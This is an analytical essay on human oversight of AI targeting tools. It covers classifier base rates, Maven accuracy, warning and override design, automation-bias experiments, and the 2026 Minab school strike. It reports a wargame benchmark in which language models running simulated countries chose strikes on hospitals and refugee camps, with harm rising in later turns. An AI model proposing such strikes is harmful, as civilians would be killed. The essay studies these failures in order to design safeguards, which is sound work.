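| Invalidating condition | Civilian traffic returns or military traffic leaves, so that military vehicles become rare. |
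| Indicators | Buses and market traffic appear. The classifier flags fewer than one vehicle in ten. Eight or more of the last 20 flags that analysts checked were wrong. |
| Response | Stop using flags as evidence for nominations. Confirm each vehicle with a second source and tell the owner. |

The statement of an assumption has to be specific enough that it could prove false, and "the classifier performs well" is too vague. For evidence, the team gave numbers and a date instead of a grade such as "high confidence", because readers interpret grades differently. In 2007, ODNI's standards required US intelligence analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, and according to the National Intelligence University, the agencies then used the term "confidence" inconsistently.

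The owner belongs to the unit because the company that built the classifier cannot see the road. A new count is due on the expiry date even if nobody has noticed anything wrong. Operators and analysts can observe all the indicators without new equipment, and the team has already agreed on a response, so nobody has to invent one under pressure.

### What a flag is worth when targets are rare

As with the launchers around the river town, the rarer military vehicles are on the road, the less a flag is worth. On the figures in the entry, the classifier flags 90 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of the others. If *p* is the share of vehicles that are military, the share of flags that are correct is:

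0.90 × *p* / (0.90 × *p* + 0.05 × (1 − *p*))

Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass and one in five is military. The classifier flags 1,800 of the 2,000 military vehicles and 400 of the 8,000 others, so about 82 percent of its flags are correct. If only one vehicle in a hundred is military, the classifier flags 90 of the 100 military vehicles and 495 of the 9,900 others, so only about 15 percent of its flags are correct. Its error rates are the same in both cases, and the drop comes entirely from the smaller share of military vehicles.

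Operators may not notice this from the confidence score on the screen. Holland Michel explains that the score reflects how closely something matches earlier patterns, and a civilian truck that resembles an army truck will match them just as well on a busy market day. Poor training data can also make a model too confident. Military Times reports that Daniel Simpson, then an Air Force major general, called the Air Force targeting model that was right only a quarter of the time "confidently wrong" and blamed its failure on poor training data.

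The share of all vehicles that the classifier flags is a better warning. It falls from 22 percent when one vehicle in five is military to about 6 percent when one in a hundred is. At the entry's threshold, where the classifier flags one vehicle in ten, only about half of the flags are correct.

This indicator itself relies on the assumption that the error rates stay the same. Suppose dust raises the false-alarm rate to 20 percent on the same day that returning civilian traffic reduces the military share of vehicles to one in a hundred. The classifier would then flag about 21 percent of all vehicles, almost the same share as before, but only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. The indicator would look normal even though two assumptions had failed at once. The entry therefore also requires analysts to check a sample of flags by eye. Under the original conditions, a sample of 20 flags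 would contain eight or more wrong ones only about 2 percent of the time.

### Accuracy figures for Maven

To do this calculation for a real system, a unit needs the system's detection and false-alarm rates under stated conditions. The best-known public figures for Maven are less detailed. According to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, cited by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 percent.

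These figures are at least two years old and should not be used to judge the current version, but they show how an average can mislead. A unit that knew only the 60 percent figure would have overestimated Maven's accuracy by a factor of two or more on a foggy day. They also show that an invalidating condition can be simple to record, because anyone can see fog and an operator does not need to know why the model fails in it.

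A single accuracy figure mixes missed targets with false alarms, so nobody can work out from it how many of Maven's flags were correct. A missed launcher may endanger the unit's own troops, while a false alarm may lead to a strike on a farmer. Human checks also produce errors, since analysts who are right 84 percent of the time are wrong about one object in six. Fog presumably makes their work harder too, but the overall figure does not show by how much.

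### Assumptions about a language model's proposals

A vehicle classifier gives one of a few answers, so a team can count its mistakes, but a language model that drafts courses of action can propose almost anything. Its assumptions about acceptable harm may become visible only over many decisions. A tester can look for these assumptions by having the model make choices in a simulated war and recording them, as Drinkall did in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1.

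In each simulation, the same language model ran six unnamed countries in an air conflict. In each of 14 turns, every country could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, and the software then summarised the results for the next turn. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

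To compare harm, Drinkall gave every dual-use and civilian target a casualty value, averaged from three past attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The harm score is the average value of the dual-use and civilian strikes a model chose.

| Drinkall's results | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 66.7% | About a third | 16.7% |
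| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Across all three models, the harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Because each kind of target has a fixed value, the rise means the models moved towards more harmful kinds of target. LLaMA clearly chose more civilian strikes than Gemini, but GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from either. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly by region.

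A simulation with six countries, 14 turns and three actions per country per turn could include up to 252 choices, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were probably only 1 or 2 percent of the total. A staff officer who reads a handful of proposals might never see one, which is a good reason to test for them in large samples of proposals.

The benchmark is only a rough guide to real use. Drinkall acknowledges that the list of options, half of which were strikes, may have encouraged aggression, and there is no human baseline. The models also acted as governments, whereas a decision-support system advises staff who can reject its advice. All three models have since been superseded. The harm score also has a hidden assumption about its objective. It leaves out strikes on military targets, so it would not count civilians killed beside an airbase.

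Even so, the results suggest two assumptions to test in any planning model. The first is that its proposals remain as careful after many rounds as they were at the start. Proposals in the benchmark became more harmful in later rounds, but the benchmark cannot show whether this was because the exchange was long or because the war was getting worse, so a unit would have to test long exchanges in which the situation stays calm. The second is that a contractor can replace one model with another without changing the kind of proposals the staff receive. LLaMA chose almost four times as many civilian strikes as Gemini with the same instructions. When the Pentagon brought in other companies to replace Claude in Maven, any evidence gathered on Claude's proposals no longer applied to the system.

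### What testing at the edges can recover

No team can list everything a model has learned, because a classifier may have millions of parameters and none of them corresponds to a sentence such as "trucks here do not carry pipe". The ICRC warns of failures that nobody could anticipate in testing. A long register of assumptions can therefore falsely reassure its readers, since the most dangerous assumption may be one that nobody thought of.

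Tests at the edge of the intended conditions can reveal some of what the list misses. The team changes the conditions in the scope sentence one at a time until the classifier starts to fail. It might use video from later and later in the evening, lower the camera angle, or add dust, camouflage nets and loads of pipe. If the detection rate stays at 90 percent until half an hour before sunset and then drops to 60 percent, the team has found an invalidating condition without knowing which parameters are responsible. Probasco and colleagues recommend testing under different operational conditions so that users know where a system performs well and where it performs poorly.

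Conditions can also cause more errors together than separately, as the dust and the returning traffic did on the road. Ten conditions with three settings each produce 59,049 combinations. Testing every pair of conditions requires at most 405 tests, which may be feasible with recorded video, but it will miss failures that occur only when three conditions combine. If the classifier makes no mistakes in 300 trials, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 percent, even if conditions never change.

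Simulation can supply situations that are hard to film. Probasco and colleagues consider it much more dependable for missiles, tanks and ships than for social decisions, because people understand the mechanics of those systems and can test them. A team can therefore simulate snow on a truck with some confidence, but not how the enemy will react after learning that software is used to monitor the yard. The team needs to keep a standing entry in the register for such reactions and any other conditions the tests don't cover, instructing operators to treat the output as unverified and find another source before relying on it.

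## Showing assumptions and warnings when a decision is made

A register entry can prevent a bad strike only if the operator sees it while the nomination is still open. An operator with only two minutes won't search a register of several hundred entries, so the software has to show the relevant ones. Each entry applies to a particular tool and use, so the software can find the right entries if every output carries the name and version of the tool that produced it. When the operator opens the depot's nomination, the software identifies the tools behind it, retrieves their entries and compares each entry with current information.

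Software can make some of these comparisons alone, such as checking whether an entry has expired, whether the sun has set, or whether a classifier now flags fewer than one vehicle in ten. Other indicators need a person to check them, so the screen has to display questions such as "Have families' cars been at the gate this week?" The software should repeat the comparison when the commander is about to approve the strike and again shortly before the weapon is released, because a true assumption can become false within days.

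*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), a study with expert users of hospital scheduling software, concludes that an explanation's placement, timing, visibility and level of detail determine whether it helps people decide. It recommends short messages that point to an action, with more detail available on request. Targeting is very different from hospital scheduling, but a warning such as "munitions report two years old, get new imagery" could also be more useful to an operator in a hurry than a paragraph on data quality.

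### The first screen

For the depot, the first screen might contain the following.

| Item | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Age of the data | Munitions report is 24 months old and past its expiry date |
| Confidence | About 6 in 10 similar launcher flags were right in this month's checks |
| Unfamiliar input | Nothing, because the test did not trigger |
| Conflicting sources | Old report lists munitions; last week's imagery shows families' cars every morning |
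| Depends on | The site still stores munitions; the tubes on the truck are launch tubes |

The software should count a fact's age from the day somebody observed it and show it as "24 months old", which is easier to take in than a date. Some facts go out of date faster than others, since a bridge will probably be in the same place after two years but a truck can leave within minutes. The register gives each fact its own expiry date, so the software can highlight only the facts that have passed theirs. The screen should show a fact's age even when it is not highlighted, because a model's confidence in this morning's image does not reflect the age of a database entry.

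When sources conflict, the screen should show both with their dates. A system that merged the old report and the new imagery into "70 percent likely munitions depot" would hide the disagreement, which is the operator's best reason to look again. The screen could also suggest a check that would resolve the disagreement, such as a drone pass at eight in the morning.

The last row should stay short, because no operator would read a list of thirty assumptions. Both assumptions in it are load-bearing and vulnerable, in Dewar's terms. If the site no longer stores munitions, the building may not be a military objective, and if the tubes are irrigation pipe, the truck is not one either. The other assumptions can stay one click away.

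### What a confidence figure should mean

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so about 90 in every 100 flags scored at 90 percent should be correct. Suppose analysts check 50 trucks that the model scored at around 90 percent and find that only 30, or 60 percent, are launchers. The model is overconfident. The unit can show the measured rate instead, as in the table above, which corrects the display without retraining the model. With only 50 checks, the true rate could be from the mid-40s to the low 70s, so "about 6 in 10" reflects the evidence better than "60.0 percent".

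A confidence score that is calibrated in one place may be badly wrong in another. If the screen had shown "82 percent" beside every flag from the classifier on the main road, the figure would have been right while one vehicle in five was military, but far too high once military vehicles became rare. A confidence figure should therefore come with the place and date of the checks behind it, and the software should remove it when the register entry expires.

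A useful score is calibrated and also higher for correct flags than for wrong ones. If all 2,200 flags on the road carry the same 82 percent score, the score doesn't help the operator find the 400 that are wrong.

Someone also has to choose the score at which a detection becomes a nomination, and this choice can matter more than anything the operator does. Early press reports claimed that operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants, had only seconds to decide on each target. Kahn and colleagues think these reports are probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, the commanders had decided how many mistakes to tolerate before operators saw any names. The screen should show the threshold and who set it.

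### Inputs unlike the training data

An image model turns each picture into a long list of numbers describing the features the model uses. Each list can be treated as a point, and pictures with similar features have points close together. To detect unfamiliar inputs, the developer stores the points for the training images, and the software measures how far each new image is from the nearest stored points. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the screen shows a warning that the image is unlike the training data. Another method is to train several models separately and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

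The model's confidence score is a poor substitute for these tests. A classifier with only the labels "launcher" and "other truck" must assign one of them even to a combine harvester, and it may give that label a high score.

If the developer sets the threshold so that 5 percent of ordinary images trigger the warning, 1,000 ordinary nominations will produce about 50 needless warnings. A higher threshold will produce fewer needless warnings but miss more unfamiliar images.

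The test will work best for changes that alter the whole picture, such as snow or a new camera. It will probably miss the truck carrying irrigation pipe. The model places the truck among the launchers because it has long parallel tubes on a flatbed, so the measured distance is small. The couplings at the ends of the pipes would distinguish it from a launcher, but the model may never have learned to use this detail, because it did not help to tell desert trucks apart. Decoys are even harder to detect, since the enemy builds them to look familiar. The test will also miss a change in the depot's use if a family market has taken it over, because the roof will look the same from above as it did two years ago.

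A missing warning is therefore weak evidence that an input is familiar. When there is no warning, the screen should show no indicator, because a green tick labelled "input normal" would encourage more trust than the test justifies.

### Notice, written reason or block

When the software finds a problem, it can show a notice and let the operator continue, require a written reason before the nomination goes forward, or block the nomination until someone re-vets the target. Re-vetting means checking against current information that the target is what the record says it is.

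A notice takes a few seconds to read, which makes it attractive when time is short. It is enough for problems that would rarely change the decision, such as month-old coordinates that a second analyst has already remeasured. But people soon stop reading notices, especially if most of them don't matter.

Writing a reason takes perhaps half a minute and lets an operator who knows more than the software act on that knowledge. The reason should be something another person can check, such as "Second drone saw the truck fire at 09:40". Under pressure, operators will type or paste "Reviewed" instead, so the form should ask what new evidence the operator has, and a supervisor should read a sample of the answers.

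A block is the strongest protection against haste because neither a confident operator nor an impatient superior can dismiss it. It also carries the greatest risk, since a truck that really is a launcher may fire on friendly troops while the unit waits for an analyst. Two rules would reduce this risk. Re-vetting should take only as long as the evidence requires, so live video of the truck firing could lift a block on the truck within a minute. A block should also cover only the claim that is in doubt. Troops under fire from the truck could then act against it while the depot, whose contents nobody has checked for two years, stayed blocked.

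The level should depend mainly on what happens if the assumption is false. The munitions report is the main reason to treat the building as a lawful target, so its expiry justifies a block. The unchecked translation about "a delivery tonight" adds urgency but does not make the depot a target, so a written reason is probably enough. Commanders should settle these levels before an operation, because tired staff will be tempted during it to downgrade any warning that slows them down.

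None of the experiments described below compared these three levels, so the case for each rests on reasoning. But a notice is clearly inadequate if the operator who reads it has no authority to stop the nomination. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

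Each override should leave a record of the warning, the reason, the evidence, the person and the time, and somebody should later check what the target turned out to be and add that to the record. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people review results over days or weeks and change the system or the task. Override records support systemic oversight. Without the later checks, a high override rate could mean either bad warnings or careless operators. If operators overrode a warning 95 times in 100 and the checks almost always proved them right, the warning triggers too easily. If the checks often proved them wrong, the unit should turn the warning into a block. Probasco and colleagues want each unit to have a responsible-AI officer who documents system flaws and user mistakes, much as the services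 already report mishaps.

### Experiments with military personnel

Results from recent military experiments conflict on whether over-reliance is the main problem. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made strike decisions using a close replica of a real targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if they expected high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the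 difference.

According to the abstract, the explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. That may be right, but making officers as willing to approve a strike recommended by the software as one recommended by a colleague is not in itself an improvement. It helps if the software is right and does harm if it is wrong. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

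Australian officer cadets seemed to ignore image-recognition labels altogether when deciding whether to shoot. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes experiments from August and September 2024 in which 81 cadets played the gunner of a remote weapon. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had labels imitating those of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The rules allowed the cadets to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

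Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect. In one set of clips, the cadets did much worse when the person carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so there were mistakes that a correct label might have prevented. Dobos and colleagues had told the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, which may have led them to disregard labels entirely. A general warning that the software makes mistakes may therefore lead people to ignore its correct outputs too. The experiment was also small, with 972 decisions split across four analyses, and could easily have missed a moderate effect.

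A third experiment did find over-reliance. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making during Human-AI Interaction*, cadets and officers played drone operators who had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. The scenarios varied the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. According to *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers first rated 128 candidate situations, and five others then judged the 55 that the first group had found morally demanding. The researchers kept 15, in which the second group chose to attack only 20 percent of the time. With AI advice, participants were more likely to follow recommendations that were wrong, some of them obviously so. The researchers were surprised that cutting the time to 4 seconds did not make this worse.

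The difference between the Australian cadets and the drone operators may have arisen because the cadets' software labelled an object they could see for themselves, while the drone operators' software advised them on whether to attack. That would fit the ICRC's particular caution about tools that make recommendations, but it is only a guess because the tasks differed in so many other ways.

In the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues, all participants had to answer before seeing any advice. This forced them to judge independently, but no group saw the advice first, so the results cannot show how much it helped. The experiment also measured only half of automation bias, because participants had no chance to miss something that the software had failed to report. That kind of error matters for a depot whose record does not mention children.

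### Explanations and forced judgement among civilians

Studies of civilians suggest that an explanation helps only when it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier experiments and notes that explanations can lead people to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only if verifying the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A paragraph on why the model classified the truck as a launcher would probably not make checking that easy. Showing the video frame with the tubes outlined, next to a photograph of a local pipe truck, might do so because the operator could compare the two in seconds.

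People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared six interface features, including written explanations, confidence levels and questions from the software. Written explanations made the system seem more reliable to users, which helps only if the system is reliable. The paper also warns that explanations can lead to over-reliance or scepticism when they do not match how users think the system works.

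Some indirect evidence supports showing the assumptions themselves. *AI Watchdog* cites work on data analysis in which software broke a task into smaller goals and assumptions that users could edit, which helped them check and steer the results. The ability to edit is probably the important part, because an operator who can change "site still stores munitions" to "unknown" and see that the nomination no longer has a basis will learn more than one who only reads the line.

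Requiring people to make their own judgement has worked better than giving them explanations, though the results are mixed. The method comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty conclusions. *AI Watchdog* reports that, in experiments with a single decision, making people commit to an answer before seeing the software's reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which asking users why the AI might be wrong also reduced over-reliance, but users often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome.

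The most worrying result for targeting comes from a psychiatric study in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 participants judging patients' risk of violence. The measures did worst with people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Predicting violence from a file is closer to judging a stranger's intentions from intelligence reports than most laboratory tasks are, so a military should not assume that these measures will work for its own staff.

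Units should use forced judgement sparingly and measure the result. An operator could classify the truck from raw video before the software's label appears, because so much depends on that answer. Requiring this for every fact in the folder would add to operators' frustration and slow the work, and they would soon learn to enter anything that made the label appear. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. As a model improves, a unit may therefore have more need to make operators check the raw video occasionally.

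### When warnings outnumber the hours to resolve them

Suppose 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. They have 240 hours for 1,000 nominations, or 14.4 minutes each. If 400 of the nominations carry a warning that takes an hour to resolve, the warnings alone will take 400 hours. Spending six minutes on each of the other 600 brings the total to 460 hours, and no screen design can make up the 220-hour shortfall.

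The headquarters can accept fewer nominations. At an average of 27.6 minutes each, 240 hours is enough to review about 520 nominations. Accepting fewer gives up less than it seems to, because the law permits attacks on military objectives but does not require them. Shereshevsky points out that armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target. In his illustration, a traditional process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. A limit based on review hours would restore some of the restraint that came from slower work.

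More reviewers would also solve the problem. The work needs 39 people on 12-hour shifts, 19 more than the headquarters has. Reviewers have to be able to read imagery or know the area, and people with those skills are hard to find in the middle of a campaign. Faster checks would also help. If the system fetched the latest imagery automatically and a warning took 27 minutes to resolve instead of an hour, the original 20 reviewers could just finish the work.

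If neither is possible, the reviewers have to set priorities, and people do not do this well without help. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 psychologists and computer scientists with grading experience 82 student answers that a language model had graded. The participants had 20 minutes to check them, less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began to regrade every answer, an approach they later called inefficient. Some felt frustrated, bored or useless.

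The participants then designed a better interface on paper, working in four groups. Every group sorted or grouped the answers so that people could start with the ones that mattered most. One participant wanted to start where the AI was least confident, "where they need me most". Two groups removed the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because the buttons tempted people to grade everything again. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with research on what makes work satisfying to produce twelve design considerations, including a clear role for the overseer, a manageable workload and feedback on what each intervention changed.

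No soldiers took part in the workshops, which produced opinions and paper designs but did not measure how many errors the designs would catch. Some of the ideas would be dangerous in targeting. If the model were sure that the pipe truck was a launcher, reviewers who started with the least confident outputs would check it last. Removing the accept button makes sense for exam papers, which a university can check by sample, but an attacker has to verify every target. The finding about roles is more useful, because reviewers who do not know whether to repeat the analysis or look for its failures will probably repeat it and run out of time.

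It is better to rank nominations by the harm that would follow if the doubtful assumption were false. The system's own estimate of civilian harm cannot be used for this ranking, because it may rely on the same assumption. A building listed as a depot will have a low estimate even if it is now full of families. Reviewers should instead ask what else the building could plausibly be and how many people would then be inside. Whoever sets the ranking also decides which targets the commander will see. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) warns that AI-enabled workflows can determine the options before a commander has weighed any alternatives. The commander should therefore approve the ranking rule, and reviewers should check a few random nominations from the bottom of the list.

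Spending six minutes on each of the 600 nominations without warnings leaves 180 hours, enough to resolve 180 of the 400 warnings. The other 220 nominations can wait or go forward with their warnings unresolved. If only one in 20 of those warnings points to a real mistake, sending all 220 forward would mean attacking 11 wrong targets. A commander who accepts that risk should have to do so explicitly, with the number 220 on the screen. Nominations under a block should wait even if the commander accepts the risk.

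## The 2026 strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. As with the invented depot, the US targeting records were out of date. They still listed the building as part of a naval base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, although a fence had separated the two for about ten years. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most of the public account of the causes comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

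### From naval base to school

Evidence that the building was a school, separate from the base, was available without secret intelligence. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. Builders had apparently finished the walls and entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September. The school had also posted dozens of photos of its pupils online and appeared in Iranian business listings, Newser reported.

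One US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a digital tool that had no link to the database used for developing targets. The information never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in later years but did not update the database. These details come from unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry who spoke to Bloomberg (*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

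The same article cites a report that targeting officials were using seven-year-old imagery. Such imagery would date from about 2019, when the fence and the pitch were already visible. If the report is right, newer images alone might not have prevented the mistake, because someone would still have had to compare them with the record.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied the target data to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reports, citing people briefed on the preliminary findings, that the DIA's data labelled the school building as a military target. The missiles therefore probably hit the building planners had chosen.

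### The databases behind the target list

The authoritative US record of potential targets is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often relies on people entering updates by hand. It holds intelligence on installations worldwide, along with the national target lists and no-strike lists. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described its "long-standing deficiencies". The DIA is responsible for both MIDB and its planned replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which will automate more of the work. The June Los Angeles Times article reported that MARS is years behind schedule and that both systems are in use.

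Completing the move to MARS would not by itself have corrected the Minab entry. Straight Arrow News names both databases as sources of the outdated intelligence, and copying an old entry into a new system does not update it. The missing connections between systems seem more important. At least two tools in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the targeting database. The Pentagon acknowledges in its targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, that "no single interoperable solution has emerged".

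Updating old records by hand has been slow. In the mid-2010s, some US targeting data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to replace it. From 2017, when relations with North Korea deteriorated, the agencies began updating several thousand outdated targets there, partly by collecting new satellite imagery. Updating the critical ones took more than a year. A force that postpones re-vetting until a war is weeks away will have to choose which records to leave unchecked.

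### The warnings and the first day's targets

Centcom had to make that choice before the war on Iran. Officials and analysts rushed to update thousands of records, but many sites went onto the strike list with information more than ten years old. They began with what they considered the most dangerous targets, such as missile sites and aircraft, and had mostly updated those before the bombing started. These details are from Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian version of a July CNN report. Fixed sites had lower priority and remained largely unverified, according to *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026).

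This order made some military sense, because buildings do not move. But a building's use can change while its coordinates stay correct, as happened in Minab. If analysts first check the greatest threats to their own forces, they may check last the sites where a wrong record would kill the most civilians.

US forces then hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a count of over 3,000 for "the first days", and the Pentagon's figure for the first weeks was 13,000. If re-vetting a fixed site takes half an hour when recent imagery is available, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 42 analysts. That is a large demand on a headquarters preparing for war, but much less than the North Korean effort required.

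In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen cites CNN sources who say that senior commanders bypassed the targeting system's warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. Antena 3 reports that the system warned that the data was years old and needed rechecking, and that a senior officer had to approve adding a site with such a warning to the strike list. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied this account.

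Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds. According to a photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, the reported strikes came about 40 minutes apart. If so, the duty to suspend an attack once its target proves to be civilian could have mattered before the second strike. No public account shows whether anyone was watching the site or could still have stopped the second missile.

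### How many people died

The counts below differ partly because they come from different dates. The prosecutor's count is from DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026), the state media count is from Cohen, and the ambassador's count is from The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm in conflicts, also counted at least 95 wounded.

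| Source of the count | Killed | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| General prosecutor in Minab, April | 156 | 120 |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN, March | At least 175 | Most |
| Los Angeles Times, September | More than 150 | At least 123 |
| Airwars, October | At least 157 | "The vast majority" |

The prosecutor's count, the most detailed, lists 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 female teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Its numbers of boys and girls conflict with a United Nations statement, reported by Newser, that most of the dead were girls aged 7 to 12. In March the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed any number. The later counts of about 150 to 160 seem more reliable than the early, higher ones, although they may rely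 partly on the same Iranian records.

Zand also said the school served children of the Guard's naval personnel. If true, this might explain why the school was beside the base, but it would not make the building a military objective.

### Evidence of US responsibility

There is strong public evidence that the missiles were American. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that munitions experts had identified a Tomahawk, a weapon that neither Iran nor Israel has, in footage of a strike beside the school. According to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, the Pentagon showed a map of its strikes on 4 March with a mark at Minab's location. Photographs of missile fragments are weaker evidence. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk,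 but that CNN's reporters could not confirm whether they came from the school or the base next door.

The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump suggested in March that Iran might have fired the missile, and in July he said he doubted anyone could ever establish what happened. But officials told The New York Times that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible by 11 March.

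In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It said the failure "went beyond negligence" and found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

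### The unpublished investigation

In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom. The general submitted the findings to Centcom in April. As of early July, military leaders had not ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all relevant imagery and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that stage, and that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years.

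In mid-October, advisers to Hegseth were telling Pentagon staff that the report would stay private at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials said the investigation had been all but complete for months, while the Pentagon maintained that it was continuing. The difference could matter because a House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion, and that period would not start until the investigation formally ended.

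The US government still had not named the causes of the strike as of 22 November, according to the latest available account, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). This is a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic, so it is weaker evidence than a Pentagon statement would be.

Outsiders can therefore check how the site changed and, to a large extent, whose missiles hit it, but not the analyst's remark, the later reviews, the bypassed warnings or the reliance on Maven. Several news organisations have reported parts of this account, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

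### People, old records or AI

Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes the strike to human error. According to Newser's summary, analysts missed changes in the satellite images and either overlooked the school or never entered it in US databases. Military experts told Semafor that the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed an anomaly, they would normally have requested a computer-vision comparison of satellite images to detect changes. It is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, more use of AI might have helped.

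According to the September Los Angeles Times article, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in the Maven Smart System and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The reporters could not establish why the staff expected this. The site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and Maven listed it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had spent hours preparing such lists in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took minutes.

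Palantir, which makes Maven, denies responsibility for the data that goes into the system or for finding faults in the intelligence. It also says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake in Minab. Two people familiar with its contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that military staff often form their own understanding of what such a tool does, which can differ from the description in the contract.

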